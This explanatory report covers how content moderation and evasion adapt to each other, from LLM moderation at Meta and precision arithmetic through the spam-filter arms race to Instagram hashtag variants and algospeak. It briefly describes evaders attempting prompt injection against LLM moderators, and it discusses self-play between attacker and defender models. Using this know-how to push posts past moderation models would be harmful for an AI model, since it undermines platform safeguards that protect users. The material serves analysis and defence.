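# How content moderation and evasion adapt to each other, and what self-play shows about the contest

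## How online moderation works and how people get round it

Content moderation is deciding, under an online platform's rules, which user posts to leave up, which to show to fewer people and which to remove. In this report, "moderator" means the automated system that makes these decisions and "reviewer" means a person who makes them, though platforms often call both moderators. An evader is a user, or a program standing in for one, who tries to get a message past the moderator with its meaning intact. The definition requires intact meaning because anyone can get a post through by scrambling it until nobody can read it.

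### One post's path through the system

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of some pills, with a caption offering them for sale, to a platform that bans drug sales. The platform usually starts with the checks that need the least computation. In hash matching, software computes a short digital fingerprint (a hash) of the photograph and compares it with a database of hashes of material that people have already identified as forbidden. Platforms use hash matching chiefly against child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, so a new photograph of pills will match nothing. The software then checks the caption against a word list, and if it finds a listed term, it blocks the post or sends it on for a closer look. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a two-part series for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, includes both tools in the automation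 that platforms used for many years on a fairly limited scale. Both tools have the obvious weakness of detecting only what somebody has already entered.

If the caption avoids the listed words, it still has to pass a trained classifier, a statistical model that learns from thousands of posts people have labelled as allowed or forbidden and then scores each new post. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, dates the use of such classifiers in moderation to around 2016. Two years later, according to the first EFF article, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate that of the Islamic State and Al Qaida content the company removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. That figure leaves out terrorist posts that neither software nor people found, because it covers only content Facebook removed.

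Classifiers also go out of date. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google, describes older classifiers as dependent on slow hand-labelling and prone to miss sarcasm, cultural context and dog whistles, which are phrases with a second, hostile meaning that only some readers recognise. When drug sellers adopt a new slang term, somebody has to notice it, label examples and retrain the model.

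Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind modern chatbots, remove part of that delay. Under an approach called policy-as-prompt, the platform puts its written rule on drug sales into the model's instructions, adds the user's post and asks whether the post breaks the rule. Staff can then change how the system moderates by editing the rule, without new training data (*Policy-as-Prompt*, 2025).

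This flexibility makes decisions less consistent. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), even minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter the decision on an unchanged post. Kath and colleagues cite similar evidence that a model may rate the same implicitly abusive sentence as harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another. LLMs are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a problem older classifiers do not have. Because an LLM follows instructions written in text, an evader can try to write a post that the model will treat as an instruction. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) gives this as one reason why policy-as-prompt is not stable enough to use on its own. *Case as Judge* instead proposes using software to retrieve past cases that closely resemble the post, with each case counting as a vote. Changing the policy then means relabelling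 the past cases.

LLMs are also slow and expensive. Kath and colleagues describe platforms using small, fast models to decide the clear cases and an LLM to decide the unclear ones. An evader may therefore need to fool only the small model. If that model scores the pill advertisement as plainly harmless, the LLM never receives it.

Some posts reach a human reviewer because the software's score was inconclusive, another user complained or the user who posted appealed. LLMs summarise long comment threads or video transcripts for the reviewer, and draft explanations that point the user to the relevant rule. The reviewer's decision can then serve as training data, so mistakes that someone catches can change how the software moderates later posts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trained its moderation LLMs partly on reviewers' past rulings in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta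 increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

### How far language models had taken over by 2026

Kath and colleagues divide abuse detection into four stages and find uses for LLMs in all of them. In the first, label and feature generation, LLMs write artificial examples of abuse and label real ones; one project in the survey produced 274,000 toxic and benign statements about demographic groups this way. In the second, detection, they screen live posts. In the third, review and appeals, they help reviewers and users as described above. In the last, auditing and governance, they attack the system to find weak points and check past decisions for bias. The survey gathers published research and industry practice but does not count deployments, so it shows that LLMs have a role at every stage but not how many decisions they make.

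Meta is the best-documented case of a platform shifting moderation work from people to AI. In January 2025 it began using LLMs to give a second opinion on some content. In March 2026 it announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors, while keeping people for the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts (Meta, 2026). By June, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by heise online, LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests, and the company expected them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain content types by the end of the year. TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off reviewers in favour of AI systems. York and McSherry conclude that automation is now a permanent part of how platforms govern speech, and that the question now is under what conditions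 companies should use it.

Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well the new systems work. In Meta's tests, the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations. Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts they should leave alone, according to the summary in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate, since the systems could do better than people on average but worse in particular languages.

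Meta and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, disagree more sharply about evasion itself. Meta says its new systems can adapt to "rapidly changing and regionally specific code words, emoji meanings, and slang". The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists coded language, sarcasm and humour among the things LLMs struggle with. Meta's averages cannot show which view is right, because they do not separate out posts deliberately worded to get past the system.

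### Thresholds and false positives

To turn scores into decisions, the platform has to choose a threshold, the score above which the moderator acts. It may choose two, so that the highest-scoring posts are removed at once and those between the two thresholds go to a reviewer. Wherever the platform sets the threshold, the moderator will wrongly flag some permitted posts, which are called false positives.

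An invented example shows why moderation errors are so hard to avoid. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts, and 1% of them, or 100,000, break its rules. Its moderator catches 90% of the rule-breaking posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It correctly removes 90,000 posts and misses 10,000. It also removes 99,000 of the 9.9 million permitted posts, which is more than the number of forbidden posts it removes.

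The culprit is the base rate, the share of all posts that break the rules. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for the share of rule-breaking posts that the moderator catches and *f* for the share of permitted posts that it wrongly flags. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In the example, precision is 90,000 out of 189,000, or about 48%. If only 0.1% of posts break the rules and nothing else changes, precision falls to about 8%. Base rates can be that low in practice. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of forbidden nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

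Raising the threshold reduces wrongful removals but leaves more forbidden posts up. Suppose a higher threshold catches 70% of the forbidden posts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the permitted ones. Wrongful removals fall from 99,000 to 9,900 and precision rises to about 88%, but the number of forbidden posts left up triples to 30,000.

Meta's reported precision at the end of the first half of 2026 was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, far better than the invented moderator's. The number of wrongful removals is still large. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put them at under 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users produced in that quarter, which means up to 100 million for every 100 billion items. Precision also does not count misses, so a company can raise it simply by removing less. Social Media Today made this objection to Meta's 2025 figures, pointing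 to a steep fall in action against bullying and harassment. Precision also depends on who decides what counts as correct. When Meta changed its reviewer training and review procedures in 2025, its measured prevalence of several kinds of forbidden content rose, and the company attributed this largely to the change in labelling.

An evader only needs a message to score just under the threshold, even if it still looks suspicious. The platform has limited room to lower the threshold in response, because any increase in the rate of wrongful flags applies to millions of permitted posts.

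### Who evades, and by what means

Many evaders, including scammers and spammers, want to make money. Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, along with 10.9 million accounts connected to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Other evaders want to harass someone or run a covert political campaign behind invented personas.

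But many people who disguise their words want to discuss permitted subjects, such as suicide, sex education or politics, and fear that a moderator will mistake their posts for forbidden ones. The fear has some basis. The second EFF article cites internal Meta documents, leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which say that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time. It also describes repeated misclassification of LGBTQ+ material as adult content. LLMs have not removed the problem. Kath and colleagues report that general-purpose models, tuned to be cautious, tend to flag medical terminology and discussions of historical violence. False positives therefore probably lead more people to disguise their words, which makes disguise a less reliable sign of a violation. A moderator that learns to treat it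 as one will catch sex educators as well as scammers.

People evade moderation in four broad ways. The crudest is to change spelling or symbols, such as the "1" in the "v1agra" of old spam emails. A reader recognizes the word at a glance, but a simple word list needs an entry for every variant.

Substituted words are harder for the audience to understand. The best-known example is "unalive", used for "kill" or "suicide", and emoji can also serve as substitutes. Algospeak is the name for wording altered so that people still understand it but automated moderation is less likely to. A platform can add a substitute to its list after learning of it, but if the substitute is an ordinary word, the list will also flag posts that use it in its ordinary sense. MetaTox, one system in the Google survey, instead keeps a store of terms and their implied meanings and gives the relevant entries to an LLM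 along with the post. New slang can be added to the store without retraining.

Abuse that is implied may contain no odd word for a moderator to find. Kath and colleagues give the example "He's one of those people", which is hostile or harmless depending on who "those people" are. In one dataset made up mostly of implied abuse, human labellers agreed only moderately about which statements were harmful, so the labels used to train a moderator are uncertain too.

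Finally, the evader can leave the message alone and change the account or the platform. A banned user opens a new account, or a group moves its conversation elsewhere. Some people prepare by creating accounts in bulk. Meta's threat report for the second half of 2026 described about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which Meta judged were probably a stockpile of "pre-aged inventory" (Meta, 2026). Reading posts one at a time does little to stop these tactics, so platforms look for accounts that post in step with one another, or for a sudden shift in an account's writing style, which may mean that its owner has sold it.

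### Two sides that adapt

In co-evolution, each side repeatedly adapts to the other's latest behaviour. For example, a platform adds a word to its blocklist, users switch to another, and the platform's next update has to account for the new word.

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen because they cause it to make mistakes. A platform does a simple version of this when it labels the disguised posts its classifier missed and retrains the classifier on them.

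In self-play, a model improves by playing against itself or against an opponent that learns at the same time. In moderation, the players are usually an attacker, which writes inputs meant to cause errors, and a defender, which must handle them correctly.

Kath and colleagues recommend training moderation systems against automated attackers, which they expect to produce defences "immunized against evolving threats in real-time". But their survey also describes a "Safety-Paradox", in which better defences spur more sophisticated attacks. The first expectation implies that the contest between moderators and evaders should converge, perhaps on a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, while the second implies that it will keep escalating. Which outcome should we expect, and does the answer for models in a training loop also hold for people on a platform?

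## The cycle of detection and adaptation, measured in email spam

Email offers the longest record of a contest between evaders and moderators. Spammers and the people who write spam filters have been adapting to each other since the late 1990s. Millions of old spam messages and old releases of the filters are archived, so a researcher can run a filter from 2004 on spam from 2008 and see how much it misses. Outsiders can rarely do this with social media, because platforms keep their moderation systems and the posts they remove private.

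### Four phases

The clearest description of the cycle nevertheless comes from a social media company. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the software Facebook then used against spam, fake accounts and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up their passwords). It divides the contest into four phases.

In the attack phase, the evader is sending messages and the platform has not noticed. In the detect phase, the platform has noticed, but messages still get through while it trains a model or adds links to a blocklist. The defend phase begins when the new model or blocklist takes effect and the messages fail, though the evader does not know it yet. Once the evader finds out, the mutate phase begins. It lasts until the evader has a version that works and a new attack phase starts.

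Stein and colleagues put the evader in control of the first two phases and the platform in control of the last two, based on whether the evader's messages arrive. They still arrive in the detect phase, while the platform is working to detect them, but not in the mutate phase, while the evader is changing them.

The platform therefore wants the first two phases to be short and the last two to be long. User reports and software that spots unusual activity shorten the attack phase. Facebook shortened the detect phase by building its system so that engineers could load new rules and models without restarting it. Hiding the response from the evader lengthens the defend phase, and basing the response on something that is hard for the evader to change lengthens the mutate phase.

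Speed matters because attacks on a social network can grow exponentially. In one phishing attack charted in the paper, the phishers began with a few accounts, stole passwords, and used each stolen account to send more messages. The system detected the attack in the eighth hour. Stein and colleagues would accept some loss of accuracy to act sooner, preferring a 2% false-positive rate today, on an attack that affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000. This reasoning is weaker for a slang term that spreads over months, since delay does not multiply the damage every hour as it does in phishing.

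The paper's aim is to make attacks unprofitable, and a little arithmetic shows which phases matter most for that. Suppose a scam earns *v* dollars an hour while its messages get through, the attack and detect phases together last *T* hours, and reworking the scam afterwards costs *c* dollars. One turn of the cycle then earns

profit = *vT* − *c*.

A scammer who earns $50 an hour for 12 hours and spends $200 on reworking makes $400. If the platform cuts the 12 hours to six, the profit falls to $100. If it also doubles the cost of reworking, the scammer loses $100 on every turn and has no reason to continue. Prolonging the defend phase helps by making the scammer wait longer between profits, but it doesn't change the profit per turn, and a patient scammer with many schemes running can tolerate the wait.

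Moderators should therefore consider more than accuracy when choosing features, the measurable properties they rely on. A feature that separates spam from ordinary messages almost perfectly today is of little use if the spammer can alter it in a minute. Stein and colleagues describe how, in Facebook's early years, phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines, and Facebook filtered them by their text. The phishers then inserted punctuation, HTML tags (the formatting code of web pages) and images. Facebook turned to users' spam reports, the odd formatting itself, and the IP addresses, or network addresses, from which the messages came. To get round the address checks, the phishers needed networks of hijacked computers, called botnets, or relays in many countries. Stein's slides for a talk the same year, *Protecting the Graph* (2011), describe domains and URLs as "cheap" and text as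 "cheaper".

Email researchers had reached the same view. Nick Feamster of Georgia Tech argued that content filters were losing because spammers could change their content more easily than anyone could build a filter, and proposed relying on network properties instead.

The costs change, however. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) report in *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* that specialists infected computers and rented them to spammers, in at least one case for $3 per computer per month. Blocklists of bad addresses usually updated every hour, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address within the hour before moving to the next. Some evasions also can't be detected from network features. When malicious software runs on a Facebook user's own computer, its messages come from that user's usual address, and Stein and colleagues found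 that users' spam reports were more effective in such cases.

### What evaders learn, and what users should be told

How long the defend phase lasts depends on what the evader can find out. An evader learns from a removal that one version of a message failed, and can post several versions and compare the results to see which detail mattered. A notice that names the broken rule narrows the search. Lost reach is harder to interpret, since a post may get few views just because few people care about it.

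Facebook used this ambiguity deliberately, letting suspected phishers see their phishing messages while hiding them from the intended victims. An evader can counter this by also controlling a receiving account. According to Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, spammers opened accounts at Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, and kept sending themselves test messages until they understood how to beat the filter. Some also watched these accounts during a mass mailing and changed tactics partway through.

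Hiding moderation decisions from users makes mistakes harder to correct. If a platform wrongly hides a sex educator's post without notice, the educator does not know to appeal, and the platform does not learn of its mistake through an appeal. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, therefore requires companies that host users' content to explain why they removed a post, demoted it or suspended an account. The company must name the law or rule at issue and the facts it relied on, say whether it used automated tools, and tell the user how to contest the decision. The duty extends to covert demotion, often called shadow banning.

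The Act makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a platform may still withhold explanations from spammers. But the platform must first classify someone as a spammer, and because some of those classifications will be false positives, the people it misjudges most badly may get no explanation.

Platforms argue that disclosure helps people who want to game their systems, and an episode from 2018 seems to support them. Facebook had published details of Rosetta, a tool that reads the text inside images and was then processing a billion images and videos a day. Within about a week, according to WIRED's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook’s Meme-Reading AI*, followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory were making memes with obscured fonts and backwards writing, hoping the tool could not read them. Nobody established whether the disguises worked. Tarleton Gillespie, who studies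 content moderation, told WIRED that such attacks are useful because designers can learn from them where a system is weak; a company that shields its system from them may not discover the weakness until it matters most.

Facebook had published how its tool worked, whereas the European duty mostly concerns telling a user which rule a post broke. An honest user who reads "We removed this because our rules forbid selling prescription drugs" learns what to change, while a drug dealer learns nothing new. "We removed this because of the third word" would help the dealer. A platform can name the rule without revealing what triggered the removal, although an evader who receives enough of these explanations can still work out some of what the moderator responds to.

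Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert used 32 million posts on the discussion site Reddit to test whether explaining removals changes users' behaviour. Their 2019 paper *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* reported that explanations reduced the odds that a user's later posts would also be removed. The result favours disclosure, but removals could fall because people learn to follow the rules or because they learn to avoid detection. The first explanation is likelier for most Reddit users, since most are not running scams.

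Secrecy therefore holds back ordinary users more than professionals, who can afford test accounts. It still delays professionals, since testing takes work. SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, is completely open. Anyone can download its rules, so a spammer can run a message through it before sending any copies.

### Six generations of one filter

SpamAssassin checks each message against several hundred rules, such as one for misspellings of "Viagra" and another for a subject line entirely in capitals. Each rule has a score, and the filter adds up the scores of the rules that a message matches. If the total passes a threshold, usually 5.0, it treats the message as spam.

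*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) tested six releases of SpamAssassin, from 2002, 2003, 2004, 2005, 2007 and 2009, on the same 2,223,353 spam messages. The messages came from an archive that the programmer Bruce Guenter has kept since 1998 by leaving bait addresses for spammers to find. The researchers switched off the rules that consult outside blocklists because they could not reconstruct what those lists had contained years earlier. The test therefore measured how well each release's rules recognized the content and structure of each year's spam.

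The rules became less effective after release. For every release except the newest, which had been out for less than a year, the average number of new rules that a spam message matched fell after the release date. The developers' removal of old rules also suggests this. Only 308 of the 655 rules in the 2002 release remained in the 2003 release.

Guerra and colleagues also checked which release had the most rules matching each message. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best match for more than 65% of spam from 2006 but less than 30% of spam from 2007. Most releases did best on spam from the year before they came out. Developers write rules for spam they have already seen, so a new release is partly out of date from the start.

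The fall from 65% to 30% may partly reflect a change in what the archive collected between 2006 and 2007. Wang, Irani and Pu studied a later version of the same archive for *Is Email Business Dying?* (2014) and asked Guenter about a large spike in 2006. He attributed it to one bait address that accepted mail for any name at its domain. The address had collected growing amounts of spam, mostly duplicates, and he shut it off after 2006. Guerra and colleagues found that the 2009 release would have been the best match for the spam of several earlier years, except 2006. They took this as a sign that spammers had briefly used unusual tactics, but a flood of near-identical messages into one bait address would produce the same pattern.

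Their other main finding, which does not depend on 2006, is that old tactics persist beside new ones. In 2010 the newest release was the best match for only 60% of spam. Release 3.2.0 was the best match for more than 15%, and even older releases were the best match for the rest. The researchers also grouped messages by which releases caught them. The largest group, 41% of the archive, was spam that the 2002 release caught more than half the time and the two newest releases caught almost every time. Guerra and colleagues suppose that these messages advertised pills without disguise. About a fifth of the spam in 2010 still belonged to this group.

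Some spammers still send messages that eight-year-old rules can catch. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some rely on old mailing software or do not know the newer techniques. Others may still find the old techniques worthwhile, presumably because some recipients have poor filters or none. Spammers are many separate people rather than a single opponent, so they learn at different speeds and do not all abandon a tactic at once.

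Developers who concentrate on the latest tactics and delete old rules may let old spam back in. Every release had trouble catching one group of spam, which made up 11% of the archive. Release 3.2.0 caught a third of it, and the next release caught almost none. The researchers therefore recommend combining old and new filters.

### Which tactics disappear

Calton Pu and Steve Webb had studied the same archive in 2006 with a single SpamAssassin release. Borrowing from biology, they distinguished extinction, in which a tactic falls to zero or nearly zero during the study, from coexistence, in which spammers go on using a tactic that filters detect. Guerra and colleagues added the date each rule appeared, which let them compare how common each tactic was before and after SpamAssassin had a rule for it.

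| What the rule detects | Release | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed message identifier imitating Outlook | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line entirely in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Message written only in HTML | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |
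| Sending computer identifies itself by a string of numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Guerra and colleagues class the first four as extinct and the last three as coexisting, but "extinct" is the wrong word for a tactic that still appears in 18% of spam. The use of illegal characters in subject lines fell at first, then rose above its earlier level, and fell again only after 2008.

The two lists fit the idea that tactics survive when they are hard for spammers to abandon. The ten extinct tactics with the largest declines all concern wording, formatting or faulty headers, which a spammer can fix by editing a template or updating a program. Of the ten coexisting tactics with the largest increases, five concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the receiving server. Hijacked home computers are often recognizable from this information, and a spammer who depends on a botnet cannot easily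 send from anything else. This interpretation rests on two short lists, and the growth of botnets in those years would have made such traces more common regardless of filtering.

The same difficulty affects every before-and-after comparison of this kind. The HTML tricks that spammers used to hide words from filters spread in 2003 and then slowly declined. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin first included rules against them in its June 2004 release, and they take this as support for Pu and Webb's view that detection drove the tactic out. But the decline began at the end of 2003, months before that release, so SpamAssassin's rules cannot have started it. Other filters may have, since Hotmail and other services were detecting such tricks at about that time.

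The timing of filter rules can also make it look as if spammers reacted to them when they didn't. The researchers report that SpamAssassin's developers mainly wrote rules for kinds of spam that had grown to at least a tenth of the total. If people write a rule when a tactic is near its peak, the tactic will usually be less common afterwards, even if no spammer learns that the rule exists. Spam also changes for reasons unrelated to the rules, such as a new product to sell or a new mailing program.

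An experiment could in principle separate these explanations, but it would have to assign different rules to separate groups of evaders who do not share information. Facebook's system could withhold a response from a small comparison group of users and apply it to everyone else. That comparison shows whether the moderator is flagging the right messages, but it cannot measure how evaders adapt, because evaders who notice the response will change the messages they send to both groups.

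Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* repeated Pu and Webb's study in 2008 on a different set of 169,274 messages, from a personal mail server and a system serving about 3,000 school users in South Africa. They classified 51% of SpamAssassin's tests as extinct, close to the 48% in the original study. Coexisting tests made up 31%, compared with 13% in the original, and the rest had no clear pattern.

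The agreement on extinction is weaker evidence than it appears. Pu and Webb had not published their procedure for sorting the tests, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent one. The new procedure counts a test as extinct if it was consistently absent from the mail, so the extinct group may include tactics that these recipients never encountered. The two studies also used different versions of the filter, and only 383 of the 795 tests in the older series remained in the newer one. The replication shows that both patterns occur in a second body of mail, but it cannot establish how common each one is.

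### Fast tricks and slow spam

Terry Sullivan, a researcher in the volunteer Anti-Spam Research Group (ASRG), found that spam changed slowly. ASRG's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003) reports his analysis of about 2,500 messages that had accumulated over two and a half years. He tested the belief that spam changes constantly and concluded that "glacial" described the change better than "volatile". The closest he found to volatility was "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology for long stable periods interrupted by short bursts of change.

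According to Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan recorded which SpamAssassin rules each message matched and then used principal component analysis, which condenses many overlapping measurements into a few combined ones. Two combined measures retained 86% of the information. The one holding 70% stayed the same over time, and the one holding 16% changed.

The sample was small and probably came from one mailbox. Thomas Juntunen wrote on a mailing list in 2004 that he had saved all his spam since late 2000 and that Sullivan had analysed it. ASRG had found in a separate experiment that everyone receives much the same spam, which would make relying on a single mailbox less of a problem. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman disagree because, in their experience, spammers use different techniques on different recipients and aim some attacks at large services such as Hotmail.

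Their account of Hotmail describes much faster change. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to the service disguised letters as numerical codes. The trick was easy to detect because legitimate mail hardly ever uses it, and its share fell to 0% in 2004 after filters began looking for it. Over the same period, the share of spam that split words with invisible HTML tags rose from 7% to 15%. This second trick had many variants, some hard to detect. Spammers adapted within a week of deployment to filtering techniques that had worked well on years of stored spam.

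Sullivan and the Hotmail researchers measured different things. A spammer who gets blocked changes whatever set off the filter and keeps the product, the sales pitch and most of the layout. By Sullivan's measure such a message has hardly changed, but the small change may be enough to get it into the inbox.

The Hotmail paper also reports that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on spam only a few weeks older. But when the researchers tested old and new filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to performance. Both results make sense if spammers rotate among tactics. This month's spam differs from last month's, so a filter needs recent examples, but once it has them, the new spam is no harder to recognize than spam from years ago. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman left open whether spammers were making absolute progress or only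 rotating among tactics, which game theorists would call a cycle.

Phishers still rotate between attachment formats. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026), PDF attachments carried 79% of the QR codes that hid phishing links in April 2026 and 58% in June, while the share in Word documents rose to 40%. Microsoft had seen the two formats trade places repeatedly over the previous year.

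### Email in 2025 and 2026

Spam made up roughly 10% of email in 1998 and as much as 80% by 2007, according to Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman. Wang and colleagues cite an industry figure of up to 90% for 2011. For 2025, the security company Kaspersky (2026) puts it at 44.99%, counting scams, phishing and malicious software as spam. These figures come from organizations that see different parts of the world's mail, so they support the conclusion that spam's share has fallen a lot since its peak, but not a precise estimate of the fall. They also count all the spam sent, including what filters block before people see it. Even in 2007, only a small fraction got through.

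Counting phishing has become harder, partly because filters have improved. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, relies on people forwarding suspicious messages to it. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) notes that mail systems sometimes block these reports because they look harmful. Phishing campaigns reported to APWG fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second. Microsoft counts the messages it detects, which fell from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June of that quarter. A campaign may consist of a few messages or millions, so the two counts can move in opposite directions and both be accurate.

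The same Microsoft report contains the best recent evidence on changes that are difficult for evaders to make. Tycoon2FA rented out ready-made phishing tools. In March 2026 Microsoft led an operation against the servers and domains the service ran on. Phishing linked to it fell 92%, from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June. The operators lost the protection of Cloudflare, a large web-security company, and moved many of their new domains to Russian registrations. They did not regain their former scale, and no single competitor replaced them. Phishers had changed attachment formats within weeks, but Tycoon2FA's operators had not rebuilt their infrastructure after three months.

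Microsoft was assessing its own operation, and the steepest monthly drop, 74%, came in May, two months after the operation. Still, a sudden intervention against one named service is easier to interpret than filter rules introduced gradually. Evaders could also use channels other than email. By the end of June, malicious calls through Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and calling service, had risen to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. Microsoft does not show that Tycoon2FA's former customers were making them.

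Automation has also shortened the time available for detection. In under three hours on 1 June 2026, one sender impersonated executives in emails to more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organizations. The sender included no link or attachment and asked only for a reply. The emails passed the standard checks that a message comes from the domain it names, because the sender controlled that domain. A response in the eighth hour, like Facebook's in 2011, would have come after the mailing ended.

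Gmail's text model RETVec, which Google announced in November 2023, counters altered spelling, one of the easiest ways to evade a filter. A classifier has to turn words into numbers, and many systems do this by looking up words or word fragments in a fixed vocabulary, where a misspelled word may match nothing useful. RETVec works from the individual characters, and its developers trained it to give an altered word nearly the same numbers as the original. Google reported that adding it to Gmail's spam classifier raised the detection rate by 38% and cut false positives by 19.4%, compared with the previous version. Moving the classifier's threshold could not have improved both. A spammer facing such a filter has to change the wording, which is harder than changing a letter because the new wording also has to persuade the reader.

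Google has said that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software. More recent outside figures come from Validity, a company that sells services to bulk senders. Alaa, in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says*, reports Validity's finding that the share of these senders' mail reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97% in the first quarter of 2026 to 81.57% in the third. The drop could mean that Gmail has become better at filtering unwanted mail, or that it is misjudging more mail that recipients want.

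Since 8 September 2026, Google has let American political committees bypass Gmail's usual spam filtering if they pass verification and security checks and keep their spam rate below 0.3%, according to Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*. Verification alone has a poor record against spam. When SenderID, an early system for confirming a sender's domain, came out in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did, because they could register a domain and truthfully confirm that their mail came from it. The 0.3% limit adds a condition that senders cannot meet just by registering a domain.

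## How users' wording and communities change under moderation

Unlike most people who receive spam, people who read disguised posts on social platforms are often looking for them, and they learn a new spelling about as quickly as the writers do. Members of a group can then use the spelling to help recognize one another, which gives them a reason to keep it even where no filter would block the plain one.

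### Restricted tags on Instagram

In 2012 Instagram restricted some of the hashtags people used to share posts presenting eating disorders as a way of life, removing some from search results and putting warnings in front of others. Stevie Chancellor of Georgia Tech and four colleagues studied the community's reaction in 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), people mostly stopped using the banned tags and replaced them with misspellings. The 17 restricted tags had an average of 40 variants each, and one had 107.

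Posts under the variants drew 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts under the original tags. The researchers thought Instagram's search was partly responsible. A search for an original tag had once returned only that tag, but now it returned dozens of near matches that Instagram had not blocked. Posts under the variants also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community.

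A change in who was posting could produce the same figures even if the restrictions made nobody more extreme. Suppose 100 people post under a tag and 20 of them write about suicide. If the tag disappears and 50 of the other 80 stop posting, the share writing about suicide doubles to 40%, although nobody has changed what they write. People who learn a new spelling are probably more committed than those who don't. The study does show that the restrictions failed to break up the community, and that those who stayed still had plenty of content to view.

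In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) examined more than two million Instagram posts and found that altered hashtag spellings became more common over time and moved further from the standard ones. Newcomers drove the change by adopting the most extreme spellings when they joined, and those who did tended to stay active longer. Posts with more heavily altered tags also received more likes.

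A filter alone doesn't easily explain this. Changing one letter is enough to escape a block on an exact word, so a user who only wanted to avoid the block could have stopped there. Instagram may have blocked some early variants and pushed people to change the spelling further, but Stewart and colleagues also point out that unusual spelling builds solidarity and sets a group apart from outsiders. If newcomers used it to show that they belonged, lifting the restrictions would not necessarily have brought the old spellings back.

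Strict moderation looks better in a comparison between platforms. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) examined 2.6 million tweets, 14,816 TikTok videos and posts from 46 Reddit forums about dieting, body image and eating disorders. On Twitter, the most lenient of the three, users formed closed groups in which posts glorifying anorexia flourished, while discussion on TikTok and Reddit leaned more towards recovery. TikTok sent people who searched for content promoting eating disorders to mental health resources, and Reddit had banned forums for such content in 2018.

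However, their method may make TikTok look better than it is. The researchers searched for tweets and videos using the same list of terms, and TikTok blocks searches for some terms of this kind. If TikTok users had switched to other wording, as Instagram users had, the search would have missed their videos. The platforms also differ in design and in who uses them, so moderation may not account for the whole difference. The Instagram and Reddit studies are still compatible, because Instagram hid words but left the people who used them connected, whereas Reddit closed the communities where such people met.

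### What TikTok creators do, and why

The name "algospeak" for such wording became widely known in April 2022, when Lorenz (2022) described it in the Washington Post article *Internet ‘algospeak’ is changing our language in real time*. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* describes Daniel Klug as a co-author of one of the first academic studies of algospeak. He and two colleagues interviewed TikTok creators in the summer of 2022. To find participants, they compiled 70 terms already in use, searched TikTok for videos that used them and wrote to 198 creators. The 19 who agreed to talk had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers, and many made videos about sex education, LGBTQ+ life or race.

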